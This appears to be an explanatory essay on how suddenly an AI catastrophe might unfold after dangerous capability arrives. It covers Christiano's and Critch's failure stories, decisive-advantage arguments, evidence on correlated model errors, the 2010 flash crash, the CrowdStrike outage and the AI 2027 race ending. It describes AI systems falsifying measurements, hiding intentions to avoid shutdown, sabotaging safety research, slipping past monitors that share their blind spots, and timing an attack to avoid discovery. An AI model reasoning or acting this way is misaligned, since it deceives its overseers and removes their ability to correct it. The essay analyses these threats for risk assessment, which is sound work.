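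In time, machines build the sensors, the networks that carry the data and the systems that inspect the results. People can't tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons without asking another AI. Some watchdog systems warn of danger, but people can no longer tell which warnings are true, so they stop listening. Countries could still shut everything down for a while, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

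Then the systems take over the measurements. They exploit weaknesses that machines have planted in the sensors, disrupt communications and destroy cameras too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and permanently replace the training data with favourable reports, so every measurement they were trained on shows that all is well. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The onset is sudden because of the patches. If the systems took over only some of the sensors, the rest would record it, and the systems would lose reward. A takeover would increase their reward only if it captured nearly all the measurements at once. Better monitoring removes the small failures that would otherwise have come first, so there is less warning before the catastrophe.

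In his 2023 talk, Christiano describes a range of ways to cheat a measurement. A system could flatter the people who rate it, write code that fools their tests, falsify logs, tamper with a server so that nobody can investigate, or help disempower humanity so that nobody can ever correct its score. He thinks it fairly likely that people won't see AI systems move through this range one step at a time, because any step short of the last is a mistake for the system if people will detect and penalise it.

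As in Carlsmith's example of lying, a system that people catch cheating might learn not to cheat, or it might learn to cheat only when nobody can correct it afterwards. Christiano found it unclear which of these training would produce. If systems mostly learn not to cheat, the patches make the world safer and catastrophe doesn't happen this way. He expected that laboratory experiments would probably give clear evidence in advance if the problem was real, and he put the chance of catastrophes like this at tens of percent.

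Readers of the 2021 story raised other objections. One asked why a security AI wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano agreed that it would if people could understand its evidence, so the story works only if the plot relies on things that people can't follow even when someone points them out. Another reader asked why all the AI systems seemed to be on the same side. Christiano replied that they compete constantly, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would. But a world in which humans are deceived is a good outcome by the standards of many systems, so they may all push towards it, with or without an agreement.

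In his main forecast, Christiano expects alignment to be somewhat easier than in the story, society to be less competent and the outcome to be better. The story assumes that about three years pass between a world that is already rather strange and explosive technological progress, and he guesses it will really take between three and thirty. He thinks a much slower takeoff would make the story significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problem.

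The onset could also be less sudden if training taught each system to care only about its own reward record. Each system would then have to seize only the computers that held its record, and the systems could fail one at a time. Even in the original version, losing control takes much longer than the final attack, and the point of no return passes while everything still looks good. Experts who think about the catastrophe are not surprised by it, and can't point to a single event that they could have prevented.

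Neither of Christiano's stories in *What failure looks like* includes rates or probabilities from which to calculate U. In *dynamical models of ai governability*, the AI research group EleutherAI presents a mathematical model of the race to keep oversight working. The model includes two processes from Christiano's stories: people lose the ability to measure what they want, and influence-seeking patterns spread unobserved. EleutherAI knew of no earlier quantitative treatment of that race.

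### A modest lead that becomes decisive

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single AI project could overpower everyone else even if capabilities never jumped. The project would need what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a large enough lead in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination. Sotala (2016) wrote in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that the usual route to this advantage is a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one.

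Kokotajlo assumed a soft takeoff, which would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since industrialisation began, a thirty-year lead had often been enough for one country to conquer the rest of the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after iron-hulled steamships arrived. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, a gap that gives the stronger player about a 90% chance of winning. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a thirty-year lead is between three years and about four months.

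Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. A project could maintain one by keeping its discoveries secret while using everything others published, so it wouldn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Espionage might not close the gap in time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or AI would gain a decisive advantage in such a takeoff at 30% or more.

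His critics said he had treated the leader as too self-sufficient. One pointed out that if the Germany of 1939 had been moved to 1910, it would have lost the trade and supplies its army depended on. Christiano argued that an AI project also needs equipment and private innovations from others, so projects that trade would outpace one that kept everything to itself. Dai suggested that a project could get around this by selling AI services without revealing how they worked, as Google does with its search engine.

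Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 important ideas a year, and a decisive lead is thirty years, or 3,000 ideas. The front-runner is three years ahead, with 300 ideas that nobody else has. Progress then becomes ten times faster, so the world produces 1,000 ideas a year. A three-year lead is now decisive, but it requires 3,000 ideas, and the front-runner's 300 put it less than four months ahead.

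A decisive lead becomes less likely as progress spreads more widely among projects. If the front-runner made all its own discoveries, its stock of private ideas would grow as its research accelerated, and it could stay three years ahead. But if 90% of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would accelerate almost as much as it did. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

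Parts of the argument still hold. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive lead. A government could also tax the whole AI economy and put the money into one secret project. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, already controlled by its own AI, taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it.

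A decisive lead gives an AI an ability and so sets the danger date, but the AI may be too cautious to use that ability, or may try and fail. If it did attack, the onset could be sudden because the defenders' weapons would be obsolete, whereas taking over a government by lobbying might take years. A shrinking lead would give the AI a reason to act before its rivals caught up. A decisive lead is therefore a better reason to expect a short lag (L) than a short U.

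### Waiting for a spark

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research describe a model in which AI gradually accumulates access. In this model, even if people are careful at first, economic and military competition pushes them to give AI wider permissions and more sensitive work, until society reaches the state of vulnerability. The report compares this state to sitting on a powder keg.

When the spark is something other than misalignment, the report calls it a pure malfunction. Its example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI language models. When users asked what a certain very rare string of letters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead.

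Loss of control may then follow immediately, or it may be "suspended", meaning that it is coming but has not happened yet, perhaps because an AI system is still gathering resources or because safeguards are holding it back. People may not know which of these is true, or even that a loss of control is pending. Suspension lengthens L but does not affect U, and Stix and colleagues allow that the eventual loss of control could be quick or could develop over time. In their model, harm could begin without much further preparation because everything it needs is already in place. A sudden onset would require something more, such as close connections between the systems.

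Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that something would eventually trigger a catastrophe. Even if researchers solved alignment, every system would have to run without malfunctioning for as long as it was in service, and nobody could prove in advance that it would. The report therefore calls every deployment a roll of the dice, repeated whenever a system's abilities, permissions or surroundings change.

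The conclusion would be right if the chance of a catastrophe stayed the same every year, as the odds do with real dice. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. But the yearly chance may change. The table compares three hypothetical cases, each starting at 2%.

| Yearly chance | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
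| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 2% | 64% | 87% | Certain |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 2% divided by the number of the year | 9% | 10% | Certain |

The long-run risk depends on whether the yearly chances add up to a finite total. When the chance falls by a tenth each year, they add up to 20%, and the catastrophe will probably never happen. In the last row, the total grows without limit, so the catastrophe is certain eventually, but it would take about 600 trillion years to become more likely than not. We therefore also need to know how fast the total grows.

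The chance could fall if engineers corrected flaws as they found them, monitoring improved, or people withdrew permissions and so ended the state of vulnerability. It could also stay level or rise, because companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones that have new flaws and wider access. The argument that every change brings a new risk of failure is a good reason to doubt that the chance will fall towards zero by itself. But Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, so they can't show that it won't fall.

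The argument also gives too little reason to expect that a malfunction will be catastrophic. Some malfunction is almost certain over a long enough period, but the strange answer about "distribute" was a malfunction that did not cause a loss of control. To be a spark, an error has to get past every safeguard in a particular system with particular permissions. The lack of a proof of safety does not make harm likely either. Stix and colleagues use the precautionary principle to connect the two, but that principle is a rule about how to act under uncertainty, so it can justify strong safeguards without showing that a catastrophe is almost certain.

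AI systems may also share flaws, which would make the wait for a catastrophe longer and its onset more sudden. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing catastrophically in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure that year is about 9.5%. If they are copies with the same flaw and the same trigger, the chance is only 1 in 10,000, but all 1,000 would fail together.

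## Evidence that automated systems fail together

Whether a catastrophe is sudden depends heavily on whether AI systems fail one at a time or together. They could fail together for at least three reasons:

- They share a component or a flaw, so one trigger can stop them all.
- They are coupled, so one failure causes the next. A bank that can't repay its loans may bankrupt the banks that lent to it.
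- They share an incentive to defect, as in Christiano's correlated automation failure.

There is good evidence for the first two, though much of it comes from systems simpler than today's AI. The evidence that deployed AI systems would defect together is much weaker.

### What a common cause does to the odds

Engineers protect important equipment with backups, which are worth little if they all fail at once. The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate that risk. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures has a common cause that disables every component, and that the rest are independent. If each of n components fails with probability q, then

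probability that all n fail ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If five systems each have a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year and fail independently, the chance that all five fail that year is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. If β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause that disables every system, is 0.1, the chance is about 0.001, which is ten million times as high. Adding five more systems would lower the chance to 10⁻²⁰ if failures were independent, but would leave it at about 0.001 if β were 0.1.

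Yet the chance that at least one of the five systems fails in a given year is 4.9% if they are independent and 4.5% if β is 0.1. Someone who counted only the years with a failure could hardly tell the two cases apart. Even if β is 0.1, all five would fail together only once in a thousand years on average.

PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software, describes this model as the most basic model of common causes and notes that it assumes every component fails simultaneously. A real common cause might disable only three of five systems, or take a month to disable them all. So we can use the model to show that joint failure is much more likely than it looks, but not that the onset would be sudden.

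### Shared errors in language models

Research on shared flaws in algorithms predates the current generation of AI. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed the effects of many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result, a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker, but it correlates their failures and can leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would. Suppose ten firms rank job applicants with one algorithm. If it underrates a good applicant, all ten firms will reject them. Ten human recruiters might each be less accurate, but they would make different mistakes, and one of them would probably hire the applicant.

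How much damage this does is debatable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the welfare lost in a model hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk there. But hiring models are a limited guide to catastrophe because they measure the overall quality of ordinary decisions rather than the chance of a rare disaster.

The theory also leaves open whether models from different companies behave like one algorithm. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

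When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On the other leaderboard, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. According to Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, they would do so on about 74%.

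Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated a market in which every firm used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20 firms, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Shared error doesn't explain all of that gap, since even perfect judges would agree that some applicants are weak.

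Random choice is also a weak baseline for the exam questions, because some wrong answers are tempting and two models may choose the same one without sharing any particular flaw. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a study of 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two models that were both wrong would give the same answer anyway. They then scored the pair's shared failures on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

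Tieman and Markou measured how similar two models were by checking how much one model's answers to open-ended prompts helped a compression program shorten the other's. The most similar pairs had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, and the least similar had 0.086. Greater diversity went with about half as much excess shared failure, but didn't eliminate it. The score doesn't account for some questions being harder for every model, which would also make models fail together. But a task that is too hard for every system can cause a joint failure just as a shared flaw can.

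*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations that look higher but are weaker evidence. It found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. An error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. By this measure, three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never seen the same data. Some of the correlation must therefore come from events that were hard to predict.

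Software tests are closer to the engineer's problem of backups. A team can commission several programs to do the same job and let them vote, hoping they won't all contain the same bug. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with AI coding agents writing in Pascal, Python and Rust. Failure correlations could be calculated for 146 pairs of programs in different languages, and in 81 of those pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests. Programs by different agents also often failed together. All the agents worked from the same specification, so an unclear passage in it could have misled several of them.

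*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a broader experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

None of these results gives a value of β for AI systems. Most describe pairs of models making the same mistake in a test, whereas β is the share of failures that would disable every system at once. The results do rule out full independence, so a figure like 10⁻¹⁰ would be far too optimistic.

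### Groups of interacting agents

Models that make similar mistakes on separate tests might still correct one another when they interact. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this with AI traders. They divided each trader's behaviour into a part that pushes the price towards an asset's true value and a remainder that doesn't. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, their average across N traders has variance

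(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, because their quirks cancel out, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Adding more such models, even an unlimited number, would only reduce it to 0.010, about half.

More capable models also had more strongly correlated remainders, much as Kim and colleagues had found with exam answers. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The statistical evidence is therefore weaker than the reported significance suggests.

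Ross and colleagues then ran simulated markets in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value in markets with a larger share of them. Next, every trader received the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with the false ones, depending on the model.

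The experiment made failure fairly easy. The comments told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow bad instructions. Each market contained copies of just one model, and each condition had only three runs. The results are better evidence for failure from a shared cause than for a chain reaction, because the false information reached every trader directly.

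*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an error could set off a chain reaction among AI agents. One agent passes on its error, and the next accepts it as valid input. Agents built on the same model are less likely to catch the error because they have the same blind spots. This account doesn't explain how fast errors could spread, which is better documented for the older, simpler software used in financial markets.

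### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

For decades, people on trading floors handled most trading in US stocks. Automation took over gradually and came late to the New York Stock Exchange, where trading in listed stocks was mainly manual until October 2006. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the change in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), published a few months before the crash. The exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to carry out a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over roughly the same period, daily trades in its listed stocks rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million and spread across many competing automated venues.

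On 6 May 2010, investors were already worried about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program's target was to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' account of what followed. High-speed traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Heavier trading would also have raised the program's sales target. By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

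The exchange's computers then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. they had nearly returned to their level before the drop. Some individual securities kept falling after the E-mini had turned, partly because falling prices set off automatic sell orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, and a few securities sold for a penny.

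Automation had taken several years to transform trading at the New York exchange and decades to transform the market as a whole. The main collapse took 13 minutes, and most prices recovered within 36 minutes of the first sale.

The crash didn't require a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues examined individual accounts and found that the most active high-speed traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. These traders and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so they couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reported no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a mistyped order.

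Some precautions may have made things worse. Many firms' trading programs shut down when prices moved too far and stayed off until senior staff reviewed and restarted them, according to the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011). This was sensible for each firm, but it left fewer buyers when the market most needed them. Testing any one program on its own wouldn't have revealed the problem.

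The market could recover because the companies whose shares had fallen still had the same factories and customers. Investors therefore had a reason to buy again, and the five-second pause gave them time to do so. Exchanges could also cancel the most extreme trades. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee thought the pause had worked well, but doubted that it would be long enough if real news had caused the fall.

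### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In September 2024, its executive Adam Meyers told a congressional subcommittee that the company had been protecting customers for more than a decade (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). By then, its customers included organisations that run many critical services.

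The flaw was less than five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a February 2024 version of the software, which added a feature that expected 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. In testing, and in the first few updates that used the feature, the 21st field was set to accept anything, so the program never tried to read the missing item. An update on 19 July made it try, and the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

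According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. CrowdStrike trusted the update partly because four earlier ones using the same feature had caused no trouble. But none of those had really used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence about it.

The failure was sudden partly because of how CrowdStrike distributed its updates. It released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But the faulty file belonged to a separate class of rapid updates, meant to keep up with new attacks, which CrowdStrike did not release in stages. Any machine running a recent enough version of the software could crash if it received the file during those 78 minutes.

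Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were still widespread because of where those machines were used. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that airlines cancelled 3,000 flights, hospitals cancelled surgeries, and emergency call centres were disrupted.

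Customers had come to depend on the software over more than a decade, but the unfolding time, U, was little more than 78 minutes when measured by crashed computers. U was longer when measured by cancelled flights and operations, because cancellations continued while staff repaired the machines. About 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

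That repair took a lot of manual work, but it was straightforward in principle. Engineers knew what had gone wrong, and the faulty file couldn't copy itself to other machines. Computers that connected after 05:27 were safe, as were those running Mac or Linux. Over 99% of Windows machines still worked, so people could use them to share instructions and organise the repairs.

### Failure without defection

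These two cases show that automated systems can fail together within minutes, after years of growing dependence on them, even without misalignment. The selling program in 2010 followed its instructions, and CrowdStrike's software crashed because of a programming error.

The crashes of 2010 and 2024 are much better evidence that automated systems fail together than that people couldn't recover from such a failure. People recovered both times, but nothing resisted the repairs, whereas a misaligned AI might. The two cases therefore don't show that people would recover from an AI takeover, nor do they show that one will happen.

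The case for joint defection rests mainly on arguments about incentives and comparisons with human revolts and coups. Correlated errors add little to it, because the takeover Christiano describes depends on what each system expects the others to do. Two models can miss the same exam question without sharing a goal, and copies of a faulty program can crash together without detecting one another.

The studies of shared errors bear on Ngo's objection that AI systems would police one another. Kim and colleagues had some models judge other models' answers. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Some judges were especially generous to models from their own developer. An AI monitor could therefore miss another system's misbehaviour even if it was willing to report it, and adding more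 monitors that make the same mistakes wouldn't help much. It is uncertain how far this applies to a takeover, since a system seizing a data centre may be much easier to recognise than a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test.

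## How fast progress can be followed by delayed harm

A superintelligence would at first depend on people to make its chips, generate its electricity and grant it any legal authority. Even if takeoff lasted only months, this dependence could delay a catastrophe for years.

Some of the delay would come before the danger date and some after it. Suppose an AI becomes superintelligent in January 2030 but can't overpower people without robots, which take two years to build. It then waits another year to improve its odds. The harm begins three years after superintelligence, but the lag, L, is only the last year, because the AI couldn't have caused the catastrophe before the danger date, January 2032. People would see no harm for three years and might not notice when that date passed. The date would still matter, because seizing the robots in 2031 would prevent the catastrophe, while trying to seize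 them in 2032 might set it off.

### Covert preparation

Bostrom's account of an AI takeover includes a quiet period. According to a reader's summary of the relevant chapter of *Superintelligence*, the AI first improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent. It then enters a covert preparation phase, when it develops a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals and may hide its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down. In the overt implementation phase, it may be so capable that it no longer needs to hide.

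This resembles Christiano's account of systems that behave well as long as doing so benefits them. But Christiano's systems wait while society becomes more dependent on them, whereas Bostrom's AI is already superintelligent and lacks only a plan and the means to carry it out. The covert phase could last an afternoon if the AI needed only to think, or years if it needed factories.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the delay between rapid AI progress and harm could be very long. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, he argues that an advanced AI might be functionally immortal, so it might lose little by waiting decades. It could spend that time building trust and embedding itself in power grids, finance, healthcare and supply chains, until people depended on it too heavily to resist. Yampolskiy grants that a swift takeover remains plausible.

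### What a superintelligence might have to wait for

Factories and robots are the most obvious constraint. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly a robot economy could grow by comparing it with the human economy, car factories and living things. The human economy doubles about every twenty years. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might also copy itself in less than a year. Plants and insects can double in weeks, and the scenario takes this as a sign that robots might eventually do the same.

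The delay depends on the robot economy's starting size as well as its doubling time. A robot economy that began at 1% of the size of the human economy and doubled every year would take 6.6 years to match the human economy's present size. If it doubled every month, it would take less than seven months. Converting existing factories would increase its starting size. Countries converted factories this way in the Second World War, when they switched car plants to making tanks and aircraft.

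Experiments are harder to speed up than thinking. Suppose a project needs a year of thinking and a year of waiting for physical results. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than people cuts the total from two years to one year and about four days. It could run many experiments at once, or predict some results without an experiment, but thinking faster wouldn't make a crop ripen sooner. Computer experiments are limited too, by computing power. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of one system think at about 50 times human speed, but they make AI software progress only about 50 times as fast because they don't have enough computing power for experiments.

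The AI may also need access to institutions. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explains why its misaligned AI stays with its developer instead of escaping. The leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped copy would have little computing power, and the AIs still inside those companies could overtake it. People who discovered the escape would also unite against it. An AI that stayed could become the company's most trusted adviser, and then the government's. Lifland thinks it might be making nearly all of the company's strategic decisions within months, and perhaps the government's a little later.

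These needs vary by plan. Conquest through new technology might require years of experiments, while lobbying might require none. A system indifferent to its own survival wouldn't have to replace the people who maintain it. One that wanted to survive might still act before it was fully self-sufficient because, as Lifland points out, it could make deals with surviving humans for the work it still needed.

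### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge when a committee decides whether to keep using an AI that seems to be sabotaging safety research. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The developer is a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its systems are called Agent-4 and Agent-5.

| Date | What the AI can do or controls | What people experience |
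| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, already misaligned, is better at AI research than any human | Researchers at OpenBrain find suspicious behaviour |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 is superintelligent and advises senior officials | Rapid economic growth and widespread optimism |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power | Many lose their jobs, but government support is generous |
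| End of 2028 | Factories under AI direction make a million robots a month | The United States and China are in an arms race |
| 2029 | A single AI replaces the leading American and Chinese systems | A peace deal, an end to poverty and cures for most diseases |
| Mid-2030 | The AI attacks | Most people die within hours |

*AI 2027*'s race ending describes a fast takeoff, in which AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent nine months later. The AI doesn't start killing people until about two and a half years after that.

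The AI's reasons for waiting change during those years. In December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it works through existing politics and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will catch it. In 2028 it still needs people to build its factories, and it directs the workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By late 2029, everyone knows the AIs could overpower humanity. The new joint AI, also misaligned, keeps waiting because more power makes success more certain. It attacks only after its factories have filled their special zones and large parts of the ocean, and the remaining humans have become an obstacle to further growth.

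The value of L in this scenario therefore depends on which date counts as the danger date. L is two and a half years if that date is December 2027, when a coup might have worked, and a little over six months if it is late 2029, when an attack would almost certainly have succeeded. The unfolding time, U, is only hours in either case, counting from the start of the killing.

People in the story draw the wrong conclusion from the quiet years. Each week without an attack increases their trust in the AI, and they mock the safety researchers who predicted disaster.

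The factories in the story might not be able to make the AI self-sufficient by mid-2030. If they were making a million robots a month at the start of 2029 and doubled production every year, they would have made about 32 million more robots by then, equal to less than 1% of the world's workforce of roughly 3.5 billion people. If production doubled every three months, they would have made about 270 million. The scenario allows for a doubling time of less than a year, and its robots might each do the work of many people. The AI would also need to replace only the workers it depended on, not hairdressers or tax advisers. Still, a shortage of robots could easily extend the wait by years.

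Lifland told AXRP that the team hadn't thought much about the timing. He acknowledged that it might be odd for the AI to be confident that people won't take back control but not yet confident that it can manage without them. The two-and-a-half-year wait is best read as an illustration of what could cause a delay rather than a forecast of its length.

Lifland is also unsure whether a misaligned AI would kill all humans. He puts the chance below 50%, though many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Sparing people would slightly slow the AI's industrial growth but have few other drawbacks for it, and it might care about them a tiny amount. If it did spare them, the catastrophe could be a permanent loss of human control rather than sudden extinction.

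In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), an online discussion of a critique by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, Kokotajlo likewise wrote that the real end might be less tidy. He said that history is usually messy and that the team had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He could imagine something more like a war than a single decisive attack, which would make U longer without necessarily giving people a better chance of winning.

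### What waiting would cost the AI

Whether an AI would wait depends on what it would lose by waiting. Lifland thought the few galaxies a year it might lose to the expansion of the universe were too small a share of its possible resources to matter. Disasters that could interfere with its plans, such as an asteroid strike or a solar flare, are rare.

The risk of discovery could matter more. In the discussion of Buterin's critique, Lifland noted that the AIs in the scenario must prevent people from learning how to check whether an AI is aligned. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but a system only somewhat more capable than people might struggle to hide such a method for long.

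A made-up example shows how much the risk of discovery affects the best time for an AI to attack. Suppose an AI would have a 90% chance of success if it attacked today, and each year of preparation would halve its chance of failure. If people had a 10% chance each year of discovering and stopping it, it would do best to attack at once, because after a year its overall chance of success would fall to about 86%. It would do best to wait two years if the yearly risk were 2%, and six years if it were 0.1%.

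An immortal system has one less reason to hurry, but it can still lose its chance to act. Waiting for decades, as Yampolskiy describes, would therefore make sense only if the yearly risk of losing that chance were almost zero, or if preparation kept bringing large benefits the whole time.

Agent-4 can wait, even though a newer AI will replace it, because it designs that successor, Agent-5, to protect its interests. Lifland thinks the case for escaping early would be strongest if an AI couldn't pass on its goals to its successor, since it might then lose everything by staying. Close competition between companies could also favor early escape, because a rival's AI might win the government's trust first. But competition would also make escape harder, because other companies could use their AIs to look for rogue systems.

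The AI might also never attack. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, described an argument by Guive Assadi that AIs with different goals would trade with one another under something like property rights. If they killed obsolete humans and took their property, they would set a precedent that more advanced AIs could later use against them. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, and an AI that had reached them would have no smarter successor to fear. Filan replied that reaching those limits might take ages.

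### The Flash Economy

An AI could also leave people unharmed for years even if it isn't waiting for a chance to attack them. Andrew Critch describes such a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Several groups of AI systems become extremely capable within months and end up controlling the economy.

The story begins when a company releases a digital currency and free software for negotiating deals. Developers use the software to create decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses run automatically by code. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can predict how human institutions will behave and some are doing their own AI research. By day 150, DAOs have deals with almost every major company.

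People benefit enormously in the first year. One DAO buys control of many property companies and hires about 100,000 carpenters to build free homes with the help of robots. They complete 10,000 homes a day at first, and robots raise this to 100,000 a day by the end of the year. Robotic farms provide free food. Many homeowners receive cars, yachts or new houses to keep them from pressing for regulation, and DAO-run news sites make sure the public hears good things about DAOs.

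In the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid fighting one another, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Over some months, people realise that the DAOs aren't pursuing humanity's long-term interests, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, until humans can no longer survive.

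The DAOs can create early prosperity without secretly planning to kill anyone. They offer people good terms because they need human companies to supply computers, mine raw materials and build their first machines. The harm begins as they stop needing human cooperation but keep producing. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, people are safe until an AI decides to attack.

Critch takes no position on exactly how quickly the story could play out, so it has no precise U. Each new factory takes about six hours to assemble and then produces five more each day until its resources run out. If none shut down, the number of factories would multiply by six every day. At one hectare each, they would cover all the land on Earth in about 13 days. Critch has the events last months, so shortages must slow the factories' spread considerably. People would lose farmland as the factories spread, but the atmosphere contains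 so much oxygen that using it up should take far longer. U could therefore range from weeks to many years, depending on which shortage killed people first.

Critch's "Production Web" is a similar story with a slow takeoff, in which companies automate their management and then their workforces over several years. It also ends with resources gradually running out. In both stories, the catastrophe's onset is gradual because people die from the side effects of production, however quickly the AI systems became capable.

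### How fast takeoff might be

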